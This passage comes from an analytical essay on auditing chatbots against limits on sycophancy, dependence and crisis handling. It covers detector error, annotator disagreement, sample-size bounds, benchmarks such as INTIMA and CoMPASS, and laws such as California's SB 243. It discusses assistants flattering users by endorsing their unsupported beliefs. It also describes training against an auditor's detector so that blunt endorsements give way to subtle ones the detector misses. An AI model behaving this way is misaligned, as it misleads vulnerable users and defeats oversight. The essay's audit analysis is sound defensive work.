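The corrected rate is uncertain. If the hand-labelled sample contained 40 true cases and the detector found 12, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 0.18 to 0.45, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15%. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If an auditor measured the precision of 0.9 on a sample in which one reply in five was a violation, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.8% of acceptable replies. Violations are rarer in ordinary use, so these false alarms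 would make up a larger share of the flagged 3%, and the true rate would be about 7.4% instead of 9%.

Whether an assistant meets a limit can depend on which model labels its replies. By Gemini's labels, boundaries, pushback and referrals rose from 0.97% of GPT-4.1's replies in the first week to 2.50% in the fourth. Claude Opus 4.8's independent labels of the same conversations showed a rise from 2.9% to 6.0%. The rate more than doubled in both sets of labels, so the trend is fairly secure, but the level depends on the annotator. Under a 3% limit, GPT-4.1 would have passed every week with Gemini as the detector and failed by the fourth with Claude.

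For sycophancy, the relevant label is agreement with a belief, and the correction again depends on which researcher's labels are used. Gemini's precision and recall were 0.91 and 0.31 against the first researcher's labels, and 0.55 and 0.46 against the second's. Gemini put 1.9% of all replies in this category, which the formula corrects to 5.5% by the first researcher's standard and 2.3% by the second's. The assistant would therefore exceed a 3% limit by the first standard but meet it by the second.

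### What an inside audit would add

Outside researchers often have to work from chats that users donate. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals involving chatbots. Researchers can use such collections to study how a harm develops, but not to estimate how common it is. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites an analysis that found sycophancy in over 70% of more than 391,000 messages, but the messages came from people who had fared badly.

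An auditor with access to the provider's records could do better. The following file is an illustration of what a provider training under limits could hand over:

- **Limits and their history.** Each limit, the definition of the event it counts, and every change, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.
- **Effective weights.** The influence each channel actually had in training, after any normalisation.
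- **Multiplier logs.** The multiplier on each limit throughout training, alongside the measured cost.
- **Fresh samples.** Recent conversations that independent raters score without knowing the provider's own scores. If the records include the probability of each reply, the auditor can also use off-policy evaluation to estimate how a stricter version would behave.
- **Results by group.** Rates for each group of users, and for the users with the worst results.
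- **Repeats.** The same measurements after every update, and again after users have spent several weeks with the same version.

The history would help most after an incident such as OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy update, when outsiders had only the company's word for which signals had changed. The multiplier logs and the fresh samples are most informative together:

| Multiplier at the end of training | Provider's measured rate | Independent raters' rate | Likely explanation |
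|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Below the limit | Below the limit | The limit had no effect, and the assistant would have met it anyway |
| Positive and steady | At the limit | At the limit | The limit is working |
| Positive and steady | At the limit | Above the limit | The provider's detector misses cases, or real users differ from the training prompts |
| At its maximum | Above the limit | Above the limit | No policy meets all the limits, or the multiplier isn't having its intended effect |

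An outside auditor would see the same excessive rate in the last two cases. A better detector would help in one, but in the other the provider may have to revise a limit or fix the training method.

A provider that uses fixed weights would have no limits or multipliers to show. Its file could still include the effective weights and the measured rates, but the auditor would need an outside standard to judge them by.

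### How much a sample can establish

Suppose independent raters read 2,000 conversations about suicide and find no inadequate reply. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{2000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a $p$ of about 0.15%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same bound. A single failure would raise the bound to 0.24%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

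This doesn't show that failures never happen. On a service with a million such conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 failures.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and the raters catch every failure. If the 2,000 conversations came from 100 users with 20 each, and a user's conversations had a correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 1%. If the conversations were independent but the raters caught only 30% of failures, the bound would be 0.5%. Chu and colleagues faced the problem of non-independent data with Replika, where a few very long transcripts supplied most of the 26,000 turns. The median conversation had 30 turns, while the mean was 564.

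Averages can also hide heavily reliant users, as in the first section's example of ten users. An average reliance of 0.2 can mean that 80% of users bring 5% of their troubles to the assistant and the other 20% bring 80% of theirs, since $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. The auditor should therefore report the spread as well as the average, for example by giving the share of users whose reliance exceeds one half, which is 20% here.

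How the auditor samples can also change the result. If the heavily reliant users hold four times as many conversations as the others, they account for half of all conversations. An auditor who picked conversations at random and averaged their users' reliance would get 0.425 instead of 0.2. The auditor should sample users when checking a limit on dependence, and sample replies when checking a limit on individual replies.

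Estimating the failure rate for a small group takes a larger sample than estimating the overall rate. In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, a group that accounts for 5% of conversations contributes about 100. If none of those contains a failure, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the group's failure rate is below about 3%. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the assistant treats all the groups alike.

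Chu and colleagues set aside comparisons with too little data, which left 518 of 735, and then applied stricter tests. Only five differences passed the strictest test, and all of them concerned the topic of conversation. The more worrying findings, such as GPT-4.1 asking fewer questions of users with high depression, anxiety and loneliness scores, remain exploratory. An auditor with the provider's full logs could test them properly, if users had agreed to supply such scores.

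### Training against the auditor's measure

Repeated audits give a provider a reason to train on the score the auditor uses. Suppose 10% of an assistant's replies endorse an unsupported view. Half of these are blunt, and the auditor's detector catches 90% of them. The other half are subtle, and the detector catches only 10% of them, so the measured rate is 5%.

The provider then trains against the detector. Blunt endorsements fall to 0.5% of replies, but subtle ones rise to 9% because users still like them. The measured rate falls by almost three-quarters, to 1.35%, while the true rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

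This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because training exploits the errors in any score. The auditor should therefore use a different measure from the one used in training, with private prompts and periodic human scoring. The auditor should also track the gap between its measured rate and the provider's, since a growing gap suggests that the assistant is learning to avoid the detector. Follow-up surveys are harder to exploit than a text classifier because they don't score the wording of a reply directly, but an assistant might still raise its survey scores by flattering users.

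### What benchmarks add

Benchmarks give every model the same input, which an audit of real conversations cannot do. For the *INTIMA* benchmark, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on 53 Reddit posts about relationships with AI to define 31 user behaviours, such as naming the assistant or preferring it to people. They had language models write 368 prompts that express these behaviours. Another model, Qwen-3, judged whether each reply encouraged companionship or maintained boundaries.

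All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. None of the four is current, but their results still show how a single score for boundaries can hide differences between topics. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed intimacy, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when they disclosed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness.

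Each INTIMA prompt gets one reply, so the benchmark cannot detect slow change. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of up to 12 turns. A language model played one of four users, including a student and a widowed retiree, who began with an ordinary request. In some conversations the user gradually treated the assistant as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In a control condition the user did none of these. Repeating each combination of user and condition five times with each of eight models produced 800 conversations. Two AI judges scored each reply on seven signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment.

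Singh and colleagues found that the models' average scores from the main judge ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight models scored significantly higher than in the control condition. The other two were both Claude models. The main judge was also a Claude model, but the other judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order.

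The judges agreed much less on anything other than that order. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a zero, and its average score in the control condition was 1.21, compared with 0.29 from the main judge. The judges reached different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned tests of whether a particular kind of pressure raised the matching score, and on seven of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect. If a regulator set a limit of 1.0 on the average score, all eight models would meet it by the main judge's scores, but the average model would exceed it by GPT-5.2's scores even without pressure.

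*CoMPASS* is therefore better suited to ranking providers than to enforcing a limit. It may also be weak at comparing successive versions of one assistant, which an auditor needs to do after an update. The correlation between the judges' scores was 0.80 across all conversations, mostly because the models differ so much, but averaged only 0.47 among conversations with the same model. The prompts and scoring code for *CoMPASS* are also public, so a provider could train on them.

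The outside audit and INTIMA even differ on whether more follow-up questions are better. Chu and colleagues treat these questions as valuable engagement with a distressed user, while Kaffee and colleagues count them as a way of retaining users when they prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs. INTIMA also credits referrals to other people. GPT-4.1's change over four weeks, with fewer questions and more referrals, could therefore look like a decline under the audit and an improvement under INTIMA. Both views are plausible, since a question can help someone think or just keep them talking. A provider should decide which questions it wants before setting a limit on them.

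### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant with memory could fall under this definition. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

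From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Under the law, the report "shall include only" the number of crisis referrals and the operator's protocols on suicidal thoughts, so it cannot include weights, limits or any measure of dependence.

The number of referrals isn't very informative by itself. It can rise because more users are in crisis, detection has improved or the service has grown, and it excludes cases the operator missed. The number would also be higher for an assistant that referred distressed users elsewhere while engaging with them less.

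According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits and prohibited "reward systems" that foster addictive engagement. The enacted law contains neither provision. "Reward systems" probably meant features that reward users for coming back, not the reward used in training.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Auditors may take money from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law does not require any company to undergo an audit, and the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A company may still want an audit, because a court can treat a completed one as relevant but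 not conclusive evidence. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 defines the audits it covers as checks on the controls needed to comply with state law. Since SB 243 sets no limit on dependence or sycophancy, an audit of such limits would probably go beyond that definition, though a provider could still commission one.

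New York's law on AI companions has a similar emphasis to SB 243, with a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, come closer to addressing a well-being limit. Help Net Security reports that they call for preventing overdependence and the replacement of social interaction. To check compliance, a regulator would need a measure of dependence and a level that counts as too much. Neither set of rules appears from these descriptions to require providers to disclose weights or limits, although summaries can leave out such details.

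Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what users see, and the reasons for their relative importance. Of these duties, this comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose an objective. A video app could comply by explaining that watch time matters more than likes, without publishing a numerical weight or the minimum it sets for any other signal. The article covers how platforms select and rank content, so it would not ordinarily apply to how a chatbot chooses its replies.
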